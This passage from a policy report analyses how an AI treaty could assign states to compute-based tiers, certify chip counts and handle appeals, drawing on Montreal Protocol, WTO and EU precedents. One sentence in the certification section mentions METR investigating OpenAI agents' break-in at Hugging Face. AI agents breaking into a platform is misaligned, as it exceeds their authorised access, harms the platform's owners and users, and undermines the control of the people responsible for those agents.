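| Inspections of large sites | Chips in the state | Visits fall in step with current stock |
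| Licensing of large training runs | Chips the state's developers use | After 12 months below the exit line of the lowest tier that requires it |
| Protection of model weights | Dangerous models the developers hold | When the weights no longer exist or no longer need protection |
| Preservation of training records | Past training runs | A fixed number of years after each run |

Suppose a state that has entered the upper tier receives one routine inspection a year for every 100,000 H100-equivalents it holds. State A would receive 12 a year with a stock of 1.2 million, and three if it sold all but 300,000. It would gain little by getting rid of a few thousand chips before a count, since that could change the number of inspections by one at most.

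The duty to protect weights should last as long as the weights exist, but it is hard to tell when they are gone, because an inspector can watch an engineer erase a drive but can't show that no other copy exists. In practice, the duty would probably last until anyone could download an equally dangerous model, since protecting the old one would then achieve little.

If the treaty compared models by overall benchmark scores, State C's duty might end almost as soon as it began, because C's best model is about as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model was in December 2026. But open-weight models trail by longer in cybersecurity, so C's model could still be better at hacking than any model available for download. The treaty should compare models on dangerous abilities and keep the duty in force until a public model matches C's on all of them.

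If State C lost all its chips, it would have no data centres to inspect but would still have to guard its model. If State B's tenants left with their chips, B would have no models to guard. Once its record-keeping duties expired, it would have only the duties of whichever lower tier its remaining stock put it in.

In 1997, the parties to the Montreal Protocol similarly accepted South Africa as a developing country, a status that brought lighter controls, according to UNEP's *Decision IX/27*. South Africa had promised not to resume producing or consuming substances it had already phased out, and not to ask the protocol's fund to pay for commitments that developed countries had made before the 1997 meeting.

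### Reclassification under the Montreal Protocol

The protocol's lighter tier, with its ten-year delay, had a deadline as well as a limit of 0.3 kilograms per person. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country could qualify only if it was below the limit when the protocol entered into force for it, or at any time after that until 1 January 1999.

The parties moved several states to the lighter tier as data came in. They had provisionally left out Malta and Bahrain in 1991, but UNEP's *Decision V/4* records that in 1993 they admitted both, with effect from 1991, because their consumption was below the limit of 0.3 kilograms. The same decision kept out Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates for exceeding the limit, but allowed for a change if new data warranted it. Kuwait then moved to the lighter tier from 1994 and the Emirates from 1995, according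 to UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002).

Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia later moved to the stricter tier, so Malta and Cyprus had each entered the lighter tier and then left it. UNEP's *Definitions and classification*, an index of the decisions, lists all five moves as made at the state's request. All five states joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013, and EU law required the faster phase-out, which probably explains the requests.

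When a developing country's consumption rose above the limit, UNEP's *Decision IV/15* had the parties consider its case individually, at the country's request, rather than move it automatically to the stricter tier. Remedies included measures such as reduction schedules and financial help. The protocol is therefore a better precedent for moving states down based on measured data than for moving them up, though even the moves down went through a committee or a meeting of the parties.

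The 1999 cut-off addressed a problem that could also arise in an AI treaty. Before that date, a developing country in the stricter tier could qualify for the lighter one by making the cuts the stricter tier required. If an AI treaty obliged upper-tier states to reduce their chips, they could leave the tier by complying with it, and would then be free to build back up to the entry line. A limit on a state's chip stock that still applied after it left the tier would prevent this.

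The parties still admitted Turkmenistan to the lighter tier in 2004, under UNEP's *Decision XVI/39*. That seems consistent with the cut-off because, according to the request UNEP circulated, Turkmenistan's consumption had always been within the limits. The cut-off apparently restricted when a country had to meet the test, not when it could apply.

UNEP's *Decision VI/5* let a state correct its data for a given year, with an explanatory note, but not change its tier for that year. Brunei's revised figure for 1994 was below the limit, yet UNEP's *Decision IX/33* moved it to the lighter tier only from 1 January 1995, based on its 1995 data. This rule gives states less reason to rewrite old figures, but it can leave an honest state in the wrong tier for a year.

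The parties did distinguish a mistaken classification from a real change when it came to funding. Decision VI/5 urged states that moved to the lighter tier not to ask the fund to support their national programmes, except for states whose first classification had rested on incomplete data and later proved wrong.

### The income test for export subsidies

The subsidies agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has a more mechanical rule. It generally prohibits export subsidies but exempts the least developed countries, as well as other poor countries listed in Annex VII(b) until their income per person reaches $1,000. In the WTO's *Preparations for the 1999 Ministerial Conference* (1999), the Dominican Republic and several other members objected that the agreement did not provide for countries whose income fell sharply after they lost the exemption, and asked that such countries regain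 it automatically.

Ministers agreed to this at Doha two years later. Under the WTO's *Implementation-Related Issues and Concerns* (2001), a country leaves the list once its income per person has been at least $1,000 in constant 1990 dollars for three consecutive years and its latest figure in current dollars has also reached $1,000. The country returns to the list if its income per person falls back below $1,000.

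WTO's *Updating GNP per Capita for Members Listed in Annex VII(b)* (2013) applied the test to 21 countries. These three show how it works, with income per person in constant 1990 dollars:

| Country | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Still exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana | 1,003 | 1,013 | 928 | Yes |
| Sri Lanka | 989 | 1,039 | 1,153 | Yes |
| Egypt | 1,023 | 1,041 | 1,066 | No |

Five of the 21 countries had lost the exemption, and none qualified to return because all five still had incomes above $1,000. The type of dollars used made a large difference. In current dollars, 19 of the 21 had incomes above $1,000 in 2011, including Guyana with $3,246. The Doha decision does not specify which type of dollars to use for a country's return or how many years its income must be below $1,000, which makes disputes more likely.

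The WTO's subsidies committee was still reviewing these calculations at a meeting in April 2026, according to ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). The committee's chair reported at the meeting that 100 members had not submitted their 2025 subsidy notifications. The income test can work despite such poor reporting because it uses World Bank data, but a chip count would depend much more on states' own declarations.

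The timing also favours the lighter status, since a country takes three years to lose it and perhaps only one to regain it. That is reasonable when the danger is that poor countries lose help too early. An AI treaty should make the lighter tier slower to regain than to lose, because a state that leaves the upper tier too early could train dangerous models without inspectors.

Both precedents also use indicators closely tied to the obligation. A country that stops consuming ozone-depleting chemicals stops adding to the damage, and one whose income falls is less able to do without subsidies. A state's chip stock is similarly tied to the need for inspections, but not to the need to protect existing models, so neither treaty supports lifting the duty to protect weights when that stock falls.

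A treaty with reversible tiers must also specify what happens if a state graduates a second time. The subsidies agreement was unclear even about a first graduation. *Developing Countries and Export Subsidies* (Regulating for Globalization, 2019) describes a dispute over whether countries that lost the exemption had to end their export subsidies at once or had eight years to do so. India argued for eight years, and a WTO panel ruled against India in 2019.

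If every graduation brought a new grace period, a state could gain time by leaving the upper tier and coming back. Decision VI/5 avoided a similar problem by giving states that moved to the lighter tier only the remainder of their ten-year delay. An AI treaty could likewise give returning states only the unused part of their grace period, and require states to keep their licensing laws in force after they leave the upper tier. If State A had used its full 12 months the first time, it would have to meet the upper tier's duties as soon as it re-entered.

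## Deciding who certifies the data

Whether a state enters the upper tier or returns to a lighter one depends on measured figures, and a government near the threshold will often dislike the result. The treaty therefore needs a certifier, a body whose finding on the data has legal effect.

Certifying a figure involves collecting the data, checking them, calculating the total and declaring the result. Suppose State A reports 1,010,000 H100-equivalents. Its companies counted the chips, inspectors visited some sites to test the count, an analyst applied the conversion factors, and an official notice moved A to the upper tier. Collecting the data requires access, and checking them also requires independence. Calculating the total involves little discretion if an annex lists the conversion factors. Rival states must have agreed to accept the body that declares the result.

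### Who could do each job

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Access | Speed | Independence | Acceptability to rivals | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Good, if its laws require companies to report | Weeks | None | Low | Collecting |
| Its AI safety institute | Good for models, weaker for chips | Weeks | Limited, since the government funds it | Low to moderate | Collecting, running tests |
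| Companies | Complete for their own chips and models | Days | None | Low | Collecting |
| Private evaluators | Whatever companies allow | Weeks to months | Moderate | Moderate at home, low abroad | Checking models |
| Other states' intelligence services | Partial, but needs no consent | Unpredictable | None from their own governments | Very low | Suggesting sites to inspect |
| Treaty secretariat | Whatever the treaty grants | Weeks | Moderate to high | High | Checking, calculating, declaring |
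| Expert panel | Through the secretariat | Months, unless it has deadlines | High, if states can't remove its members | High | Judging disputed tests |

A government may not hold all the data about its companies. State C's firms rent 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad, and the cloud companies that own those chips have the usage records. The host countries would have to collect these records and send them to the certifier, which would add them to C's total.

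Intelligence services may be the first to notice an undeclared site, but they rarely reveal how they know. American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were wrong, and few governments would now accept a move to a new tier based only on a rival's intelligence. A tip from an intelligence service could justify an inspection, but only the inspectors' findings should count toward a change of tier.

### What the evidence can establish

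| Evidence | What it can show | Main limit | Needs the state's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | How many chips each buyer or country received | Chips can move later | Partly |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Can't identify the chips inside | No |
| Power records | Large, constant electricity use | Some factories use power the same way | Yes |
| Site inspection | Number and type of chips | Slow, and exposes secrets | Yes |
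| Usage logs | Who used the chips and for what | Cover only the chips in the log | Yes |
| Supervised model tests | A minimum level of ability | A low score proves little | Yes |

Sales records are a good starting point because so few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder but would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Analysts know much less about where the chips are, since Epoch AI's explorer of large sites covers less than half the world's AI compute. Outsiders can therefore check a count by owner more easily than a count by location.

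Satellite images help locate data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably reveal those above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because sites of that size need distinctive cooling equipment. An automatic classifier they cite missed four data centres in its sample, all below 10 megawatts. The limit rests on that single analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. One site at the top of that range would hold a tenth of the upper tier's threshold. Images can therefore support a declaration of roughly a million chips, but they can't settle cases close to the threshold.

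Electricity records can confirm that a declared site is running at about the declared size. They are less useful for finding undeclared sites, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. Only an inspection gives an exact count of the chips, and inspectors can compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' records.

A count by use also requires logs. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must establish that the visible chips did what the company reported and that the company uses no others. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect with extra auditing allows for companies that have strong reasons to mislead, but it concerns how one company divides its compute between activities, so applying it to a national stock is an extrapolation. If four equally large companies made independent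 errors of 6%, the error in their total would be about 3%. Near a treaty threshold, however, all four might err in the same direction, so 6% is the safer assumption. Dean and Larsen also say they are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal.

They suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks, along with the chip-conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error rate. A treaty should also require unresolved discrepancies and error estimates to be published with national figures. Without an error range, states could not tell whether a reading of 1,010,000 was really above the threshold.

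The number of chips at each location is the most practical indicator to certify first. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. But in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) wrote on 1 December that technical tools for checking what chips are doing were not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to rely on means such as inspectors and satellites.

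Evaluators can already test unreleased models if companies give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models for a one-month assessment. All four companies are American and took part voluntarily, so the pilot provides little evidence on whether a government would let a rival's inspectors into its companies.

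### METR's access at Anthropic

The fullest public example of outside access is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

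METR also saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal data. A METR statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR learned when models became available to most employees. A certifier would need such dates to count unreleased models. METR neither requested nor received access to those models for this assessment, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

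The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

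Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. A treaty would make this problem worse, because the governments that most want to check a company's figure are often those of its competitors' home countries. Larsen, Dean and colleagues, in *AI 2040*, propose an international deal with total research transparency, which would remove the secrets. States that won't go that far could let a small group of inspectors from several countries examine the evidence on site. The certifier would then publish the figure, its error range and a METR-style list of what it had withheld. No state or company should be able to redact the figure itself.

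Voluntary access can also end at any time. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A treaty inspectorate would need a legal right to the data, with a fixed consequence for refusal.

The inspectorate would also need its own money and computers. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it free use of their models. When METR investigated OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it spent roughly $400,000 in usage credits on analysing the records. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for higher usage limits, which rose tenfold in total. An inspectorate that relied on a company's models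 in this way could work only as fast as the company allowed.

Even so, METR's work shows why the party under review should not certify its own figures. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR (2026) had concluded in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. None of this proves bad faith, but when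 a figure is this close to a threshold, someone without a stake in the answer should decide which side it is on.

### Trade shares, Greek deficits and business rankings

The WTO's subsidies agreement shows how to stop a state from avoiding a finding by not reporting it. Under Article 27, a developing country that may still subsidise exports must phase out the subsidies for a product once it has supplied at least 3.25% of world trade in that product for two consecutive calendar years. Under Article 27.6, either the country notifies the WTO that it has reached this threshold, or the secretariat calculates the share at the request of any member. In 2010 the United States requested a calculation for India's textiles and clothing, and the secretariat's figures showed that India was above the threshold.

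The secretariat could make this calculation because other countries record their trade with India. An AI treaty could use chip exporters' customs records in the same way. But the calculation was open to dispute because the article defines a product as a "section heading" of the international customs code, in which one section covers nearly all textiles and a heading may cover a single type of shirt. An AI treaty should also have the secretariat calculate every state's figure on a regular schedule, since states may not want to request a calculation about an ally.

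Greece's deficit figures show what happens when a certifier can't check the data it receives. EU countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP, and they report the figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2004 revised figures revealed that Greece had understated its deficits for years, including before it joined the euro. The European Commission proposed stronger powers for Eurostat, but governments would not let it audit their accounts. Eurostat repeatedly expressed reservations about later Greek figures but could not correct them. In October 2009 a new Greek government raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%, and the final figure was above 15%.

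Governments then gave Eurostat wider access to public accounts in 2010, and a 2011 law introduced fines for misreporting. Spain received the first fine, almost €19 million, in 2015 because the Valencia region had misreported its health spending. The powers came six years after the first scandal, but an AI treaty should include them from the start, because a revision like Greece's could reveal that a state had spent years in the wrong tier.

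Greece also prosecuted Andreas Georgiou, who ran its statistical office when it produced the corrected figures. Eurostat had accepted his numbers, but a court gave him a suspended sentence in 2017 for sending them without his board's approval. A national official who reports that a state has crossed a treaty threshold could face similar pressure. Companies should therefore send their counts to the secretariat and their own government at the same time, so that no single official decides whether the secretariat receives them.

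An international body can come under pressure as well. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The bank suspended it in 2020 over irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Outside lawyers concluded in 2021 that senior managers had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition while the bank was seeking more capital from its member states. China ranked 78th in that edition and would have ranked 85th without the changes to its data. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her role. The bank ended the report in September 2021.

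Under the model treaty, companies would collect the data and the secretariat's inspectors would check them. A separate office would calculate the totals with a published formula and keep a signed record of every change to the inputs. Its head should have a single fixed term and no part in raising funds from states. Publishing a figure would count as the declaration, so no manager or committee could delay the result.

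### A monthly calendar

For a stock that doubles every seven months, the certifier could work to this timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reading date, the last day of the month |
| 10 | Companies' deadline for sending counts to the secretariat and their government |
| 10 to 25 | Secretariat compares the counts with chip deliveries, earlier readings and inspection results |
| 30 | Secretariat publishes the total, its error range and any unresolved discrepancies |
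| 75 | A finding that the state is below the line expires |

Fifteen days is too short to inspect a country's data centres, so inspectors would visit sites throughout the year and the monthly check would mostly consist of comparing records. State A's stock grows about 10% between the reading date and publication. If the trigger requires two consecutive readings above the line, State A would enter the upper tier two to three months after crossing the line, and by then it would have 1.2 to 1.35 million H100-equivalents.

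Findings below the line must expire quickly. If a finding of 700,000 stayed valid for a year, State A could have 2.3 million by the end of it. Under the 75-day limit, A's stock can grow by only 28% before the finding lapses, and the next month's figure is due 15 days before the lapse. A finding above the line should not expire in this way, because a state could then leave the upper tier by failing to report.

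Most countries don't need to report monthly figures. A state with 300,000 H100-equivalents would need about a year at State A's pace to reach the line, so states below that level could report quarterly, with a longer expiry date to match. The duty to report planned sites would cover sudden jumps.

Testing models takes more time. METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. At the current pace, METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, grows by about 60% in that period. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A certifier should therefore run a fixed set of tests within 30 days of a model's first internal use, publish the score by day 45, and leave open-ended investigations for later. The score would remain valid for that model, but the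 state's classification would need a new finding when the state's developers built a better model.

### When data are missing

When a state stops reporting, the certifier should assume that its stock has kept growing at the state's fastest rate over any three months of the past year, and add any declared site due to open. Repeating the last certified figure is easier, but it rewards a state for not reporting. If State A stopped reporting at 780,000, its official stock would never reach the one-million threshold. With growth assumed at its usual pace, A's official stock would reach one million after two and a half months, and A would enter the upper tier provisionally.

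This rule is lenient toward small states. Many governments miss reporting deadlines because they have few staff, as the 100 overdue subsidy notifications at the WTO suggest. A state with 2,000 H100-equivalents that failed to report for a year would be assumed to have about 6,600 even at State A's growth rate, and nothing would change. If only one company's data were missing, the certifier could use the manufacturers' delivery records for that company with no deduction for retired chips, which would give the company a reason to send the real count.

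Without a model test, the certifier has no result to project from. If a state blocks the test and one of its developers uses at least 32,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the treaty could presume that the state has crossed the frontier-lag line. The presumption would end once the certifier tested the model.

### When the error range includes the line

Suppose a state's reading is 1,020,000 and could be wrong by 6% in either direction. The true stock is then between about 962,000 and 1,085,000. If the treaty gives states the benefit of the doubt, this state stays in its current tier until the whole range is above the line. Under provisional classification, it takes on some duties as soon as any part of the range is above the line, and the certifier then tries to determine whether the true stock is above it too.

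The table shows when each rule would affect State A if its central reading were exactly right.

| Possible error | Benefit of the doubt | Provisional classification |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.6 months after crossing | 0.6 months before crossing |
| 15% | 1.4 months after | 1.6 months before |
| 50% | 4.1 months after | 7 months before |

With a 6% error, giving states the benefit of the doubt makes little difference. Before graduating, a state could exceed the line by at most 6% if its reading is exact, or by about 13% if the reading is as low as the error allows. With a 50% error, State A could have 1.5 million H100-equivalents before it graduated, even if its reading were exact. The rule would also reward poor records, since a wider error range delays graduation.

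Provisional classification has the opposite fault of leaving a state under suspicion until someone improves the count. A state whose count stayed at 950,000 chips, with a 15% error, could have as many as 1,118,000. Inspectors could usually resolve this with a few visits. If three large sites held 80% of the chips and an inspection cut the error there to 2%, the error for the whole stock would fall to at most 4.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15%). The state could then have at most about 996,000 chips, and it would stay in the middle tier.

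A treaty can combine the two rules by giving states the benefit of the doubt for errors of up to 6% and classifying them provisionally when the range is wider. Provisional status should require only that the state preserve usage logs and admit inspectors to its largest sites, because licensing laws are hard to introduce and then withdraw. It should last at most 60 days. If the state cooperated and the range still included the line, it would keep its old tier until the next reading. If it kept the inspectors out, the provisional classification would become final. For frontier lag, where one Chinese model's range was one to twelve months, the certifier would use the 60 days to run more tests.

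## Letting a state contest its classification

A state that graduates by mistake needs a way to correct the mistake, but a state that was classified correctly could also object just to gain time. If State A could put off its new duties for a year by disputing a figure, it would have a reason to dispute even a correct one. A treaty should therefore settle in advance which complaints a state may bring, who hears them and what the state must do while a complaint is being decided.

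### Four complaints and who should hear them

A state might complain that the data or the calculation is wrong, that the indicator misrepresents its situation, or that the rule itself is unfair.

| Complaint | Example | Who should decide | Fast procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The count includes 80,000 chips that a company had already scrapped | Expert panel, after an inspection | Yes |
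| The calculation is wrong | The secretariat used the wrong conversion factor | The calculating office, checked by a panel member | Yes |
| The indicator misrepresents the state | Foreign firms use almost all of State B's chips | Expert panel | Yes, on listed grounds |
| The rule is unfair | One million H100-equivalents is too low a line | Conference of the parties | No |

Anyone can repeat a calculation from published inputs in an afternoon. If the office mistakenly used the 4-bit speed of 100,000 B200 chips in a 16-bit count, it would overstate the total by about 680,000 H100-equivalents, and checking the treaty's annex of conversion factors would settle the dispute.

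Complaints about data take longer to resolve because an inspector has to visit the site. They matter mostly to states whose stock grows slowly. State A's growth would make up for a 5% overcount in about two weeks, so A would probably be over the threshold before the inspector confirmed the error.

A complaint about the rule itself doesn't belong in a fast procedure, because a ruling for one state would in effect change the rule for all of them. For example, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. Developers could fairly complain that the threshold is outdated, but the remedy is to change it for everyone.

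### Arguing against the AI Act's threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", so its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. When the developer notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but left this procedure unchanged.

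Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer has to supply the evidence. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished. The Commission then assesses whether the model matches the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Because the threshold stays fixed while the most advanced models improve, the developer's case gets easier to make over time. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a large excess makes the case harder.

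Safety measures aren't grounds for an exception. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a risk that the developer must manage. An AI treaty should treat domestic regulation the same way, because even excellent AI laws wouldn't reduce the number of chips a state has.

Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

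Under the European Commission's current text of Article 52, the act also allows later reassessment, but only for models that the Commission designated individually, not for those that merely crossed the compute threshold. Developers must wait at least six months after the designation to apply and must give new reasons. The article sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a developer's first arguments.

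### The Digital Markets Act's filter

A company that meets the Digital Markets Act's thresholds for a gatekeeper can also submit a rebuttal with its notification. The European Commission may reject the rebuttal without a full investigation if it doesn't "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the company is a gatekeeper. When Apple contested the status of Apple Ads and Apple Maps in November 2025, the Commission said it had 45 working days to assess Apple's arguments.

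Wolters Kluwer's *A game of hide and seek* describes four services that did pass the first stage in 2023: Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and Apple's iMessage. The Commission investigated them for about five months, during which they had no gatekeeper duties, and designated none of them. The same arrangement would do more harm in a treaty, because State A's stock would grow by 64% in five months.

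The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that has criticised the act, argues that the filter is asymmetric because the Commission can rely on the thresholds, while a company must meet a heightened standard of evidence to escape them. That description is fair, but whether the asymmetry is a fault depends on how often the thresholds select the wrong companies.

### ByteDance, Zalando and Amazon in court

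ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did not dispute the numbers. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold, according to the EU General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024). ByteDance argued that the Commission had wrongly dismissed arguments not expressed in figures and had set the standard of proof too high by demanding "convincing" evidence. It also described TikTok as a challenger to larger companies. The court replied that this had been true in 2018, but that TikTok had since strengthened its position even though Meta and Alphabet launched competing services, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU*. ByteDance lost in July 2024 and appealed that September.

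At the appeal hearing in May 2026, ByteDance's lawyer said that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also used other platforms and so were not locked in. The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups might still depend on TikTok (Foo 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). ByteDance also warned that the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers. According to Courthouse News, the Commission replied that fast growth was the reason to apply the law, which should act before a platform becomes untouchable. State A could make ByteDance's complaint about a compute threshold, and the Commission's reply would apply there too.

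An advocate general, whose advice doesn't bind the court, proposed in October that ByteDance should lose. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains the standard the advocate general endorsed. A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt, and must submit all its evidence with the notification. If it succeeds, the Commission must investigate. Schrepel objects that competition law instead puts the burden of proof on the authority and lets companies bring new evidence to court. The court had not yet given its final judgment.

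Zalando, a German online fashion shop, challenged the user count behind its designation under the Digital Services Act. The Commission had counted more than 83 million monthly users, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and wanted to count only the people exposed to the outside sellers' offers. But it could not distinguish those users from the rest, so the court let the Commission count everyone (Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*). Zalando has appealed, arguing in part that the court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

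Amazon had itself reported more than 45 million users (Pingen 2025, *GC*), and it challenged the rule rather than its user count. The court held that marketplaces of that size could pose a risk to society (Reuters 2025, *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label*). The designation interfered with Amazon's freedom to do business, but the court found the interference justified and proportionate (Tar 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*).

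Although the Commission won, it appealed too, arguing that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge the law's provisions in this way (MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026)). A treaty can avoid that argument by saying plainly that only the conference of the parties hears complaints about the rule.

All three companies lost in the General Court, and the time each case took matters as much as the result. According to Digital Policy Alert, Zalando filed in June 2023 (*General Court of European Union dismissed Zalando's appeal against designation*) and Amazon filed in July 2023. ByteDance's case was faster because the court expedited it.

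| Case | Main complaint | Filing to first judgment | State A's growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | The thresholds misrepresent TikTok | 8 months | 2.2-fold |
| Zalando | The user count is wrong | 26 months | 13-fold |
| Amazon | The rule is unlawful | 28.5 months | 17-fold |

### When the party is a state

Companies in the EU are subject to its courts whether or not they consent, but a state usually has to consent before an international court can judge it. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. An AI treaty would have to create its own procedure and bind every party to it from the start.

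A state may still refuse to take part. The Philippines began arbitration against China over the South China Sea in January 2013, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China stayed away, but the case could proceed because the convention let an outside official appoint the missing arbitrators. The tribunal ruled against China three and a half years later, in July 2016, and China rejected the ruling.

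An AI treaty should appoint its panel members in advance and keep them in office until their successors arrive. The WTO had no such safeguard for its appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. India had appealed a 2019 ruling on its export subsidies only weeks earlier. Nobody ever heard the appeal, and India and the United States settled in 2023.

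Sending different complaints to different bodies can also cause delay. Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, a neutral expert decides engineering differences between India and Pakistan, and a court of arbitration decides legal disputes. In 2016 India asked for an expert to examine two hydroelectric projects, while Pakistan asked for the court. The World Bank, which helps with appointments, paused both requests and did not resume until 2022. An AI treaty should give one named official the power to assign each complaint to a body within days.

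Evidence is also harder to handle when the party is a state. Suppose a government claims that 100,000 chips at an air base are too old to count at the rate the secretariat used. Inspectors would have to see the chips to check the claim. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access", under which a state can cover sensitive equipment or limit inspectors to certain rooms, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the compliance concern. Inspectors at the air base could read serial numbers without learning what the chips compute. If the state refused even that, the chips should count in full.

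State B, by contrast, may have no right to see the evidence it needs. The proof that foreign firms use 95% of its capacity is in cloud companies' customer records. Without them, B could lose as Zalando did, because it couldn't separate one group of users from another. The treaty should oblige the foreign firms' home states to send the records to the secretariat. The panel could then read them and give B only a summary. Under the AI Act, developers similarly get access to their file, subject to the protection of other companies' business secrets.

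### Duties during an appeal

If an appeal suspended the new duties, almost every state that graduated would appeal. During a 12-month appeal, State A's chip stock would grow from 1.2 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents. If it used those chips for nothing else, it could complete about 29 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP over that year, and inspectors would see none of them.

The EU mostly keeps duties in force while a company contests its classification. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that argues against its AI Act classification must comply in the meantime. The General Court refused to suspend ByteDance's designation in February 2024, a month before its duties took effect. In September 2023 the court's president did suspend Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice restored the duty the following March, reasoning that a suspension could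 delay achieving the law's aims for years.

The same approach would suit an AI treaty if inspections were limited during an appeal. A government can cancel a licence requirement after a successful appeal, but it can't take back what foreign inspectors have learned, so until the appeal is decided, inspectors should only count chips and check that usage logs exist. The secretariat would keep the inspectors' records sealed and destroy them if the state won and the records had no other use under the treaty.

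A treaty could also suspend the duties until the ruling if the state added no chips and its developers started no large training runs in the meantime. State B's own developers train no large models, so B would give up little by accepting, although its tenants might have to delay an expansion. State A would probably prefer to accept the duties and keep building. The offer would therefore mainly attract states that expected to win their challenge.

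### A procedure with deadlines

The timetable below starts when the secretariat publishes a classification.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretariat gives the state its data and calculation |
| 10 | The state files its complaint with all the evidence it holds |
| 12 | The panel's chair assigns the complaint, or refers it to the conference if it concerns the rule |
| 20 | Ruling on the calculation |
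| 45 | Ruling on the data, after any inspection |
| 90 | Ruling on whether the indicator misrepresents the state |

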